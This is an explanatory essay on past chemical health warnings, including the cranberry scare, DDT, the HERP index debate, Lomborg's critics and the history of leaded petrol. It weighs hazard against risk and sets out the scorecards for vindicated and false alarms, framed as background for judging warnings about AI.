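# Vindicated and overblown chemical warnings, and how far they help in judging warnings about AI

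## How a chemical warning is made and judged

In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia correctly warned that thalidomide, a sedative many women took in early pregnancy, was causing severe malformations in their babies. In 1959 the US health secretary advised shoppers not to buy cranberries of unknown origin because some carried traces of aminotriazole, a weedkiller that caused thyroid tumours in rats. Later evidence has made it very unlikely that the berries gave anyone cancer.

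J.W. Anderson notes in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* that Americans still remembered both episodes when Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* (1962), the book on DDT and other pesticides that did much to start the modern environmental movement. Dozens of warnings have followed. Here, a warning is a public claim that a chemical or technology in use, or about to come into use, does serious harm. It is vindicated if the main scientific review bodies now accept its central claim of harm, and it is a false alarm if later evidence has made that claim very unlikely. Many warnings fit neither description neatly because they were right about one harm and wrong about another. People on both sides of arguments about newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, now cite this record.

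### Hazard, dose and risk

A hazard is the capacity of a substance to do harm at some dose. Risk is the chance and size of the harm at the doses that people or wildlife actually receive. *Hazard vs. Risk*, an explainer from the European Union's food-safety agency (EFSA), uses the example of a shark, which is a hazard in the sea but poses a risk only when somebody swims with it. To estimate the risk from a hazardous substance, one needs to know the exposure (how much of the substance people meet, by what route and for how long) and the dose (how much gets into the body, usually in milligrams per kilogram of body weight).

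Substances that cause tumours in animals can differ in potency by up to a billionfold, according to EU guidelines on chemical labelling cited in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk*. The word "carcinogen" alone therefore gives almost no information about the risk.

A chemical may also have a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky give the example of alcohol in an article for the economics site Econlib. Drinking two gallons (256 ounces) of strong liquor in an hour would kill most people. If the risk of death fell in proportion to the dose, about one in 256 people who drank a single ounce would die, but nobody does. Acute poisoning therefore has a threshold. It is harder to tell whether cancer has one, because a single damaged cell might in principle start a tumour. Lacking data at low doses, regulators have often assumed that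 cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

Specialists also confuse "hazard" and "risk". For decades, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), published its evaluations under a title that included carcinogenic "risks". It changed the word to "hazards" only in 2019, according to the preamble of IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025). In *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology*, the epidemiologist Saracci (2017) lists this confusion first among four things that can distort how people judge a hazard.

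### Where the evidence comes from

Most warnings start from one of three sources. One is the animal test, in which a laboratory gives rats or mice large doses of a chemical for most of their lives and compares their tumours with those in untreated animals. The doses have to be large because a chemical that gave cancer to one person in 10,000 would almost certainly show no effect in a group of fifty rats on a human-sized dose. The results must then be extrapolated from high doses to low ones and from rodents to people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to do this by taking data from the most sensitive sex, strain and species, and it assumed a straight-line relationship between dose and risk at low doses, as the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes. Its risk estimates were therefore upper bounds, and the plausible lower bound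 was usually zero.

Studies of exposed people avoid both leaps but have other weaknesses. They first find an association, a statistical link between exposure and disease. Chance can produce an association, as can bias, such as when patients search their memories for past exposures harder than healthy people do, or confounding, such as when people exposed to the chemical also smoke more. These studies are also slow, because many cancers take decades to appear, and they can detect harm only after it has happened.

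The third source of evidence is environmental measurements, which include residues in water, food, blood or fat, and counts of the animals exposed to them. These measurements rarely prove harm to people on their own, but they are needed to estimate how much risk a hazard poses. IARC notes that exposure levels are unknown for many populations. Mechanism evidence, which concerns the biological steps by which a substance would cause the harm, can strengthen or weaken any of the three.

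### What the cancer groups grade

Since 1971 IARC has convened panels of outside experts to judge whether agents such as chemicals, viruses, jobs and habits can cause cancer. The experts grade the human, animal and mechanism evidence separately and then combine the grades. Human evidence is "sufficient" if they can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and "limited" if a causal interpretation is credible but they can't rule those out. For animals, "sufficient" normally means malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. The table simplifies the rules and adds IARC's own count for 2026.

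| Group | Meaning | Evidence that usually puts an agent there | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanism evidence in exposed people | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanism evidence (at least one from people or human cells) | 98 |
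| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else | 498 |

IARC's groups rank how sure the experts are that an agent can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Processed meat is in Group 1 with tobacco smoke and asbestos, but WHO's *Cancer* (2015) gives estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide attributed to diets high in processed meat and about a million attributed to tobacco.

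Aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks, received a hazard assessment and a risk assessment on the same day. *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC and JECFA, 2023) reports that IARC placed it in Group 2B on limited evidence about liver cancer. JECFA, the joint WHO and UN food-agency committee that sets intake limits, kept the daily limit at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams, or about nine to fourteen cans a day. The two findings are compatible because IARC asked whether aspartame could cause cancer at all, while JECFA asked about the amounts people drink.

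The latest case is cannabis smoking, which IARC put in Group 2A in December 2026 on limited evidence that it causes testicular cancer and strong evidence about how it could cause cancer. The agency repeated that its groups do not estimate how likely cancer is at a given level of use. Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) reports that shares in four cannabis companies still fell by 1 to 7 percent.

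*The codification of hazard* and other critiques of hazard labels argue that a label misleads if it leaves out potency. IARC defends the labels on the grounds that a small risk can still matter if very many people face it, and that a hazard has to be identified before anyone can measure its risk. Both the objection and the defence seem right, so nobody should use a group number alone to judge a warning about present exposures.

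Group 3 needs the same care in the other direction, because IARC warns that it is not a finding of safety and often means only that the research has large gaps. The weedkiller on the cranberries, listed as amitrole, has been in Group 3 since 2001 (IARC, 2019). Even excellent studies that find nothing cannot exclude a very small risk, so the most anyone can ask before calling a warning a false alarm is that harm be "very unlikely".

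### Three claims in one warning

A typical warning combines three claims, and each can be right or wrong while the others are not:

- the substance can do harm;
- it is doing harm at present exposures;
- the proposed remedy is worth its cost.

These claims correspond roughly to the way governments divide the work. In 1983 the US National Research Council, in a report known as the Red Book, split risk assessment into four steps, which the National Academies still summarise as hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. The first step tests the first claim, and the other three test the second. The remedy belongs to risk management, which agencies are supposed to keep separate from risk assessment. The EPA quotes the council's phrase for the two, "two distinct elements".

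In the cranberry case, the weedkiller did cause tumours in rats, so the first claim had some support. The second claim, that traces on the berries endangered the people who ate them, failed.

The case against chlorinated tap water fails at a later step, the move from identifying a risk to demanding action. Chlorine reacts in water to form chloroform, a weak carcinogen. The Wildavskys' table of risks lists the resulting toll as about 0.01 deaths per 100,000 people a year, on the pessimistic assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses. A warning that chlorinated water causes some cancer might therefore be true, but a demand to stop chlorinating would still be terrible advice. Typhoid killed about 27 in every 100,000 Americans each year at the start of the twentieth century, before cities began to chlorinate, and it now kills almost none. Chlorination accounts for only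 part of that fall, but even a tiny fraction of it would outweigh the deaths from chloroform.

The verdict on a warning can depend on which of the three claims a judge treats as central. This is one reason scorecards (studies that mark a list of past warnings right or wrong) disagree so much.

### Heeded, ignored and forgotten

A warning can be true or false, and people can heed it or ignore it, which gives four outcomes. If people heed a true warning, they avert at least part of the harm. If they ignore it, the result is a missed hazard, as with asbestos for much of the last century. Heeding a false warning costs money and sometimes harms health. If the warning leads to a rule, and later evidence shows with high confidence that the suspected risk never existed, the rule is a regulatory false positive. False warnings that everyone ignored leave little trace, so lists of past alarms probably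 contain too few of them.

Meadows (1998), an environmental scientist writing about the millennium computer bug, matched old stories to these outcomes. Chicken Little panicked over nothing. Cassandra was always right and nobody believed her. The boy who cried wolf matches none of the outcomes, because the wolf was real but he got the timing wrong. Some chemical warnings are also right about the danger but wrong about when it will come.

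The record is hardest to read where a warning was true and worked. The harm never came, so the warning may look false afterwards. This is the prevention paradox. Alex Tabarrok, an economist, calls it the prophet's paradox in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) and gives the ozone layer as an example. A critic had offered the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a case of exaggeration, a disaster that did not happen. One reason it did not happen is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. (Epidemiologists use "prevention paradox" for something else, Geoffrey Rose's observation of 1981 that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at modest risk and not from the few at high risk.)

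Anyone whose prediction failed can also use the paradox as an excuse, by saying that the alarm prevented the harm. One can test this claim by looking for damage that scientists measured before the remedy took effect, or for places where the exposure continued. The ozone warning passes this test, because scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica two years before governments signed the treaty.

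### Acting under doubt

Governments usually have to decide before anyone knows whether a warning is true. The simple rule is to act when the probability of the harm times the loss it would bring exceeds the cost of acting:

p × L > C

This assumes that the remedy would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, L should be halved. The National Academies chapter recounts that the economist Talbot Page reached the same rule in 1978 by weighing two errors. A false positive wastes C, while a false negative loses L − C, because C was never spent. Acting is better when p × (L − C) is larger than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to the rule above.

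Equivalently, the rule is to act once p is greater than C/L. If the possible loss is a hundred times the cost of the remedy, a probability just over 1 percent is enough. Page therefore held that for many environmental risks the proper standard of proof was "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety, rather than "more likely than not". The examples were food colours and the fluorocarbon propellants in spray cans, which people could give up or replace at little cost.

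An invented example shows how this affects a track record. Suppose that ten of 1,000 chemicals do serious harm, and an animal test flags all ten along with 90 of the 990 harmless ones. If someone issues a warning about each flagged chemical, ten of the 100 warnings will be right, so p is 10 percent. Suppose also that each harmful chemical does $10 billion of damage if it stays in use, and that replacing a chemical costs $200 million. The expected damage from each flagged chemical, p × L, is then $1 billion, five times the cost of replacing it, so the government should replace all 100. It spends $20 billion and avoids $100 billion of damage. The policy comes out $80 billion ahead, but a historian who checked each warning separately would report that 90 percent were false.

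If each substitute instead cost $1.5 billion, the warnings would be just as reliable, but acting on all of them would cost $150 billion to save $100 billion. The money would be better spent on a second test to sort the flagged chemicals.

So it may have been reasonable to act on a warning that turned out to be false, and a warning's being true does not justify every remedy. The rule also has limits. The National Academies chapter points out that leaning towards caution protects people only if it does not use up resources needed elsewhere or bring in new dangers, such as a worse substitute. It adds that regulators seldom have to choose between a ban and nothing. They mostly set limits, and a limit that is somewhat too strict or too lax does far less damage than a wholly wrong decision.

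A deeper difficulty is that p may be unknown. The EU's European Environment Agency distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and from ignorance, where nobody has yet imagined the harm. Its example of ignorance is the effect of chlorofluorocarbons on the ozone layer, which nobody had imagined before 1974. For such cases the agency suggests judging substances by properties like persistence (how long a substance lasts, usually given as a half-life) and bioaccumulation (its build-up in living things that take it in faster than they can get rid of it).

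Writers have drawn three different conclusions from past warnings. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, held that most alarms were overblown, largely because they were based on huge doses given to animals, without accounting for how little of the substance people took in. The European Environment Agency's case histories support the opposite view, that most warnings were right and governments acted on them too late. Allan Mazur, a sociologist, reviewed 31 warnings from the 1950s and 1960s and concluded that true and false ones usually looked different from the start.

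## The view that most alarms were overblown

Lists of false alarms usually begin with the American cranberry scare. In the 1950s growers cleared weeds from their bogs with aminotriazole, which the government let them spray only after the harvest. Some growers in Oregon and Washington State sprayed too early and left traces on the fruit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted no residue, because rats fed the chemical had developed thyroid tumours. On 9 November 1959, two and a half weeks before Thanksgiving, the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced that inspectors had found contaminated berries. He advised shoppers not to buy cranberries if they could not tell where they came from.

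Shops and restaurants across the country withdrew cranberries, regardless of where they were grown. The industry, worth roughly $50 million a year, lost much of its holiday trade. Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy, soon to be rivals for the presidency, consumed cranberries in public to show support for growers. Inspectors later cleared nearly all of the crop, and the government paid growers millions of dollars in compensation.

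Later research found that the rats developed tumours because aminotriazole stops the thyroid from making its hormones. The pituitary gland responds by releasing more of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and under constant stimulation the thyroid's cells multiply until some form tumours. According to Gold, Slone and colleagues (2002), in *Misconceptions About the Causes of Cancer*, this kind of process has a threshold, and people are less sensitive to it than rats. When IARC moved the weedkiller down from Group 2B to Group 3 in 2001, it reasoned that people would not get thyroid cancer from doses too small to disturb their thyroid hormones. It is very unlikely that anyone got a large enough dose from cranberry sauce.

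### Wildavsky and his students

The cranberry scare is also the first case in Wildavsky's *But is it true?* (1995), the best-known sceptical scorecard. Wildavsky and students at a risk-analysis centre reviewed the evidence for and against each warning, partly to show that ordinary citizens could do the same. The book has a chapter on how to detect errors in environmental and safety studies.

After the cranberries they took up the insecticide dieldrin, the sweetener saccharin, the industrial oils called PCBs, and DDT. They then examined dioxin in the defoliant Agent Orange and in the soil of Times Beach, a Missouri town the government evacuated. They looked at Love Canal, a Niagara Falls neighbourhood built on a chemical dump, and at other abandoned waste sites. They also covered asbestos in schools, the apple spray Alar, arsenic in drinking water, nitrite in food, acid rain, ozone loss and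 global warming.

Apart from ozone loss, Wildavsky found the claims of imminent catastrophe in his book "mostly false, unproven, or negligible", according to a reviewer for the *New York Times Book Review*. His chapter on Alar and asbestos in schools is titled "No Runs, No Hits, All Errors".

"False", "unproven" and "negligible" are different verdicts, though, and only the first makes a warning a false alarm. A negligible risk is still real, and evidence for an unproven claim can emerge later, as it did for some of the substances on the list. In 2001 the EPA cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre, after studies in Taiwan and elsewhere had linked it to bladder and lung cancer. In 2013 IARC classified PCBs as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1). A reader in 1995 who took "unproven" to mean "false" would have been misled, although neither decision shows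 that the original warnings got the size of the danger right.

The broader case rests on how regulators calculate small risks. In their Econlib article, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky describe the imaginary person the EPA tried to protect from factory emissions. This person lives within 200 metres of the plant for seventy years, stays outdoors all day or even day and night, and is as prone to cancer as laboratory animals bred to be susceptible to it. The agency aimed to keep that person's added lifetime risk of death below one in a million, about the average American's chance of dying in the next hour.

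The Wildavskys add that such protection can lead to deaths. Richer people live longer, so a rule that makes people poorer may do more harm than the substance it controls. They quote an estimate by the writer Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from the workplace. They therefore prefer resilience to anticipation. Because a society can seldom predict which harms will come, they argue, it should build up wealth and knowledge and use them to deal with harms as they appear. The last chapter of *But Is It True?* rejects the precautionary principle, the rule that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain, because it ignores the harm that precautions do.

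Resilience suits harms that show up quickly and stop when exposure stops better than it suits a slow cancer, where the exposure may end decades before anyone notices the disease. The argument about small risks is also in tension with the Wildavskys' claim that present measures of risk from low-level exposure have no validity at all, because the mathematical models disagree by factors of thousands. If that claim is right, the same models can't show that the risks are tiny. The sceptics needed another way to judge low doses, and two scientists in Berkeley provided one.

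### Half of everything causes tumours

Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, had devised a quick test for chemicals that damage DNA. Lois Gold compiled a database of thousands of animal cancer experiments. Their argument begins with a count, by Gold and colleagues, of how many chemicals caused tumours in rats or mice fed high doses.

| Chemicals tested | Caused tumours | Share |
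| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural, tested in both rats and mice | 79 of 139 | 57% |
| Synthetic, tested in both rats and mice | 271 of 451 | 60% |
| Pesticides made by plants | 38 of 72 | 53% |
| Commercial pesticides | 79 of 194 | 41% |
| Chemicals in roasted coffee | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Medicines with reported cancer tests | 117 of 241 | 49% |

Ames and Gold argued that if half of all chemicals cause cancer in rodents, the high doses used in the tests are the reason. Laboratories usually give one group of fifty animals the maximum tolerated dose, which is the most the animals can take every day and still live long enough to develop cancer. Such a dose often kills cells. Neighbouring cells divide to replace them, and each division is another chance for a mutation. If they are right, this injury causes many of the tumours, and a dose too small to injure tissue would cause few or none. Some test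 results are consistent with this explanation. In experiments with two dose levels, about half of the organs with a significant excess of tumours at the top dose had no significant excess at half that dose.

Critics replied that laboratories test chemicals they already suspect, so the high share of positives might reflect the choice of chemicals. Gold and colleagues accept that this bias is likely but doubt that it explains the result. Chemicals that damage DNA are the obvious suspects, since 80 percent of them cause tumours in rodents, compared with 49 percent of other chemicals. Yet 55 percent of the chemicals tested did not damage DNA. Drug companies try to screen out likely carcinogens before testing, but about half of their products still tested positive. An often-cited 1969 study found that only 9 percent of 119 chemicals caused tumours, but it used small groups of mice and stopped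 after 18 months. When other laboratories retested 34 of its negatives more thoroughly, 17 were positive.

These answers are good but incomplete. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had compared random samples of natural and synthetic chemicals. The closest substitute was a computer program's prediction, based on chemical structure, that 46 percent of 140 randomly chosen chemicals would cause tumours.

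Plants make their own poisons to defend themselves against insects. Gold and colleagues put the average American's intake of these natural pesticides at about 1,500 milligrams a day. The 200 synthetic chemicals that the FDA looks for in food, including the pesticides thought most important, add up to about 0.09 milligrams. By weight, 99.99 percent of the pesticides people eat therefore come from the plants themselves. *Dietary Pesticides*, a 1990 paper from the same group, attributes roughly half of the natural total to coffee, which supplies about 765 milligrams a day of caffeine, chlorogenic acid and related substances.

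Weight alone proves little, because carcinogens differ so much in potency.

### The index, worked through

To allow for potency, Ames, Magaw and Gold, in *Ranking Possible Carcinogenic Hazards*, a 1987 article in *Science*, proposed an index called HERP, for human exposure and rodent potency. It starts from the TD50, the daily dose that halves the proportion of animals still free of tumours at the end of a normal lifespan. A low TD50 means a potent carcinogen. The index gives a person's daily dose as a percentage of the TD50:

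HERP (%) = 100 × (human dose in mg per kg of body weight per day) ÷ (rodent TD50 in mg per kg per day)

Before the United States banned DDT in 1972, the average daily intake was 13.8 micrograms, or 0.000197 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for a 70-kilogram person. The TD50 in mice, the more sensitive species, is 12.8 milligrams per kilogram, so the index is about 0.0015 percent.

The average American got 20.8 milligrams of caffeic acid a day from coffee, or 0.297 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The TD50 in rats is 297 milligrams per kilogram, so the index for just one of coffee's chemicals is 0.1 percent, about 65 times the figure for DDT.

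Gold and colleagues add that an index of 0.00001 percent roughly matches a lifetime risk of one in a million by the straight-line method that regulators used. On that scale, DDT residues would give cancer to about 150 people in a million, and the caffeic acid in coffee to 10,000 in a million. The comparison is a reason to doubt the method rather than to fear coffee, because anyone who uses the method to call traces of pesticide a threat must also call coffee a much bigger one, and few people believe that.

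Ames and colleagues warned against using HERP as a direct estimate of human hazard, and said they could not tell whether natural carcinogens were a major or a minor cause of cancer. HERP treats all carcinogens alike, although one that damages DNA may be more worrying at low doses than one that causes cancer only by killing cells.

Perera and Boffetta (1988) made the main scientific reply in *Perspectives on Comparing Risks of Environmental Carcinogens*. They examined the assumptions and data behind the index and objected to using anything so simple to set public-health policy. Part of the 1987 ranking did rest on an uneven comparison, between the average American's intake of pesticide residues and single daily helpings of particular foods, such as a gram of dried basil. The basil scored 0.1 percent because of a chemical called estragole. In the 2002 version, which used average intakes for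 spices too, estragole scored about 0.001 percent, no more than DDT had before the ban. Coffee, which had no entry in the 1987 table, came near the top of the foods in 2002.

A ranking of carcinogens also leaves out every harm except cancer. Lead damages children's brains at doses that would rank very low on a cancer scale, and much of *Silent Spring* was about birds and fish. The index can support the claim that DDT residues gave few people cancer, but it can't show whether DDT thinned eagles' eggshells.

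### Workers at the top of the list

Critics of the sceptics often object that averages hide the people with the heaviest exposures. Ames and Gold's own tables contain stronger evidence for this than their critics offered. The highest score, 140 percent, is for workers who made ethylene dibromide (EDB), a fumigant and petrol additive, before 1977. The most exposed took in an estimated 150 milligrams a day, more per kilogram than the dose that gave half of the test rats cancer. Ames and Gold told California officials this in 1981, and the state cut its workplace limit more than a hundredfold that year.

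The federal government regulated EDB more strictly in food than in the workplace. The EPA banned it as a grain fumigant because of residues that scored 0.0004 percent, about 350,000 times less than the workers' exposure. In 1987 the federal workplace limit still allowed doses above the TD50. A study of the exposed workers found no increase in cancer, but it included too few people to rule out a small increase.

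Gold and colleagues were still asking for stricter workplace rules in 2002, when legal limits let workers take in more than a tenth of the rodent TD50 for 14 chemicals. Seven industrial chemicals were at or near the top of their ranking: EDB, butadiene, tetrachloroethylene, formaldehyde, acrylonitrile, trichloroethylene and methylene chloride. At the time, IARC rated the human evidence on each of them as limited or inadequate. It has since moved butadiene, formaldehyde, trichloroethylene and acrylonitrile into Group 1. So the ranking did rather well where it indicated danger, and people who cite it only to dismiss warnings ignore that part of it.

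The same chemical can therefore appear in both a justified warning and an inflated one. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) lists EDB among 27 scares, under 1983, when the public worried about residues in food. The Council, an advocacy group founded in 1978, updated the list in 2004. The list runs from the cranberries to PCBs in farmed salmon, and includes electric blankets, mobile phones and the claim that vaccines cause autism. The Council repeatedly finds the same faults: people extrapolate from huge doses in rodents, forget that toxicity depends on dose, demand proof of safety and fear synthetic chemicals that also occur in nature.

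Many of the entries belong on the list, above all the vaccine scare. But the Council set out to collect unfounded scares, so the list cannot show what share of all warnings were unfounded. It also groups warnings about very small risks with warnings about no risk at all.

The Council took money from companies with a stake in its verdicts. In 2013 the magazine *Mother Jones* published internal documents that listed Chevron, Coca-Cola and the pesticide makers Bayer and Syngenta among the Council's donors. This funding is a reason to check the Council's claims against other sources, which support them in the cranberry case.

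### Lomborg and the price of a life

The sceptics' case reached a much larger public in 2001 through *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, by Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist and, by his own account, a former Greenpeace member. Its chapter on chemical fears opens with the fable at the start of *Silent Spring*, in which people and animals in an American town sicken and die. Lomborg called the belief that the environment is in poor shape and getting worse "the Litany", and said he meant the book to give voters better information.

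Stevens's *New Left Review* article *Monetized Ecology* judged Lomborg's chapter perhaps the most detailed in the book. Lomborg argues that cancer cases have risen because people live longer and doctors screen more of them, while age-adjusted death rates have fallen. He then compares synthetic carcinogens with the far more plentiful natural ones, much as Ames and Gold had, and estimates that the synthetic ones kill about 20 Americans a year.

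To work out the cost of preventing those 20 deaths, Lomborg used a Danish government estimate that a complete switch to organic farming would cost about 3 percent of national income. The same share of the American economy in 2001 would have been roughly $300 billion a year, or $15 billion for each death avoided. US agencies at the time would usually spend about $6 million to prevent one death. Even if the true toll were a hundred times higher, at 2,000 deaths a year, each death avoided would cost $150 million.

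Lomborg compared this with a 1995 study by Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard that collected cost estimates for some 500 ways of saving lives. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, and the median measure to control toxic substances cost $2.8 million. A government could save many more people with the same budget by moving money from toxic substance control to medicine. This powerful argument doesn't assume that pesticides are harmless.

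The sum is less useful for judging particular decisions. Banning one pesticide that has a cheap substitute may cost very little, and most of the bans campaigners won were of that sort. The sum also counts only human cancer deaths, so it ignores wildlife and other illnesses. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later found that most of the environmental measures behind the Harvard figures had never come into force, so the figures showed how expensive some proposals would have been rather than how much governments were wasting.

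Gold and colleagues also argued that cutting pesticide use might increase cancer, because fruit and vegetables would cost more and poorer people would eat less of them. The evidence for this argument has since weakened. They noted in 2002 that studies following people over time had found less benefit from fruit and vegetables than earlier research had. In 2010 a European study of nearly half a million people, led by the same Paolo Boffetta who had criticised the index, found that each extra 200 grams a day was associated with only about 3 percent less cancer. Fruit and vegetables are still good for the heart, but any protection they give against cancer is too small to support the argument much.

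### The fight over the book

Scientists attacked *The Skeptical Environmentalist* fiercely, but mostly over other subjects. *The Naive Environmentalist* (Cross 2002), a law professor's defence of Lomborg, counted fifteen critical essays organised by *Scientific American*, the online magazine Grist and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Nearly half dealt with climate or species loss. One dealt with human health, and its author largely agreed that health had improved but gave environmental regulation some of the credit.

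That disagreement about credit matters more than Cross allows. Cross cites a drop of more than 80 percent in persistent pesticides in American fish as evidence that the prophets of doom were wrong. But the government had banned DDT and several similar pesticides in the meantime, partly because of those warnings, which makes this a clear case of the prevention paradox.

The most specific objection to Lomborg's claims about chemicals appeared in Grist. Lomborg had relied on studies in which women with breast cancer had no more pesticide in their bodies than healthy women. Those studies measured pesticide levels at diagnosis, perhaps twenty years after the tumour began and after levels in the whole population had fallen. They could not measure a woman's exposure before birth. This is a fair criticism of how much the studies could rule out, but it is not evidence that pesticides cause breast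 cancer. Later research on blood samples stored since the 1960s has given the criticism some support in the case of DDT.

The broader charge was that Lomborg had read selectively. Scientific American's *A Response to Lomborg's Rebuttal* described him as a political scientist who had examined a fraction of a vast and unsettled literature and come away confident in a simple summary. Environmental scientists also complained to the Danish authorities. In January 2003 a national committee on scientific dishonesty ruled that the book was objectively dishonest but did not find Lomborg personally guilty, reasoning that he lacked expertise in the field. The science ministry overturned the ruling that December, partly because the committee had not documented its accusations properly, and the committee dropped the case in 2004. Neither side can fairly cite the affair as a verdict on the book's chapter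 about chemicals.

Lomborg has since moved away from chemicals. Olsen and Andersen (2025), in *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics*, trace his later career at the Copenhagen Consensus Center, where economists rank the world's problems by how much good each dollar would do. They note that he accepts that climate change is a real problem and wants governments to spend heavily on new technology to deal with it.

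### What regulators took over

Regulators have adopted much of the argument about dose. In 2002 the EPA judged that chloroform, a by-product of chlorinating water, was not likely to cause cancer at exposures too low to kill cells, and it stopped extrapolating the chemical's cancer risk in a straight line down to zero dose. By then, a National Academies committee had compared 37 natural and 70 synthetic carcinogens in the American diet. According to Gold and colleagues, the committee reached conclusions similar to theirs and called for more research on the natural carcinogens.

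The margin of exposure, a measure closely related to HERP, is now a standard tool. Britain's advisory committee on carcinogens (COC) describes it in *Risk characterisation methods* as a dose with a known small effect divided by the dose people receive. This inverts the HERP ratio and replaces the TD50 with a more cautious reference dose. The committee reports growing use of the measure for substances with no identifiable threshold, including arsenic, and for harms other than cancer, as with lead. It can rank brain damage as easily as tumours, which answers one of the old complaints about HERP.

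In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about cancer because roasting produces acrylamide, which causes tumours in rodents. IARC had reviewed studies of coffee drinkers in 2016 and found inadequate evidence that coffee caused cancer. In 2019 California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) exempted coffee from the warning. The exemption covers only the chemicals that roasting and brewing produce, not contaminants such as pesticide residue.

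## The view that most warnings were right and heeded too late

In 2001, the year Lomborg's book appeared in English, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* made the opposite case. The agency asked specialists to write the histories of fourteen hazards, including radiation, asbestos, benzene, PCBs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, overfishing and mad cow disease. Each specialist had to date the early warnings, trace what people did or failed to do about them, and describe the resulting costs and benefits. The editors drew twelve lessons from these histories. A second volume in 2013 added about twenty cases, from lead in petrol to mobile phones.

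The agency's main claim is that preventing a harm imposes immediate costs on firms, which can complain about them, while delay harms people years later who may never learn what made them ill. A government that weighs the two will tend to wait too long, even if nobody lies to it. Slow diseases make the error worse, because by the time the first patients appear, decades of further cases are already bound to follow. The agency adds that in most of its cases, misplaced certainty that there was no harm helped to delay action.

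The agency's clearest figures on the harm from delay are for asbestos, which the Netherlands banned in 1993. A Dutch estimate cited in the 2001 volume put the country's asbestos victims at about 52,600 between 1969 and 2030. By that estimate, a ban in 1965, when the link between asbestos and one of the cancers it causes was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of them and saved some €19 billion in compensation and building costs.

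### Lead in petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop "knock", the premature ignition of petrol in powerful engines. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that the compound tetraethyl lead prevented it. In 1922, before the product was widely used, the chemistry professor Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. When the surgeon general asked the company about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

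In October 1924 five workers from a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of one another, the first after hallucinations and paranoia, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol, and the surgeon general called a conference for May 1925. *Lessons from health hazards*, the part of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume that covers lead, describes the conference as a one-day trial.

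The manufacturers argued that careless handling had killed the men and that the public would be exposed to far less lead. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, pointed out that conditions can be controlled in a factory but not in a whole country. Henderson and Hamilton based their warnings on what doctors already knew about how lead builds up in the body. Neither they nor the manufacturers had measurements of the danger to the public.

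A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, provided the government regulated the product. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and asked for the research to continue. This verdict was defensible on the evidence available in 1926. But the Public Health Service then failed to do the research and left the subject to the manufacturers for about forty years.

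Petrol blended with alcohol was an alternative to leaded petrol. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car on a blend with 30 percent alcohol and praised the fuel, though alcohol made from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon. In unpublished government tests in 1933, a blend with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. A commercial blend sold later in the decade cost dealers about a penny more to handle. If the extra cost was roughly a penny, even a modest chance that Henderson was right would have justified the switch.

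The leading expert during those forty years was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the industry funded. He found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in villagers outside Mexico City who lived far from any factory. He argued that if everybody carried some lead, the body must be able to cope with it.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, undermined this argument almost by accident. He had used lead isotopes to date the Earth at about 4.5 billion years, which required extremely clean samples, but stray lead kept getting into them. To find its source, he examined layers of Greenland ice, fish from the deep Pacific and ancient mummies. He and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's villagers were contaminated too, so they could not serve as a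 baseline. In a 1965 article, Patterson proposed calling such levels "typical" and keeping "natural" for levels before human pollution.

Patterson's figures proved exposure and made harm likely, but did not demonstrate it. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, looked for that harm in young schoolchildren from two towns near Boston. He collected their milk teeth, which store lead for years, because a blood test mostly reflects recent exposure. His study, published in 1979, compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their teeth with 100 who had little. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on IQ tests. Teachers, who rated 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, more often described those with more lead as distractible and disorganised.

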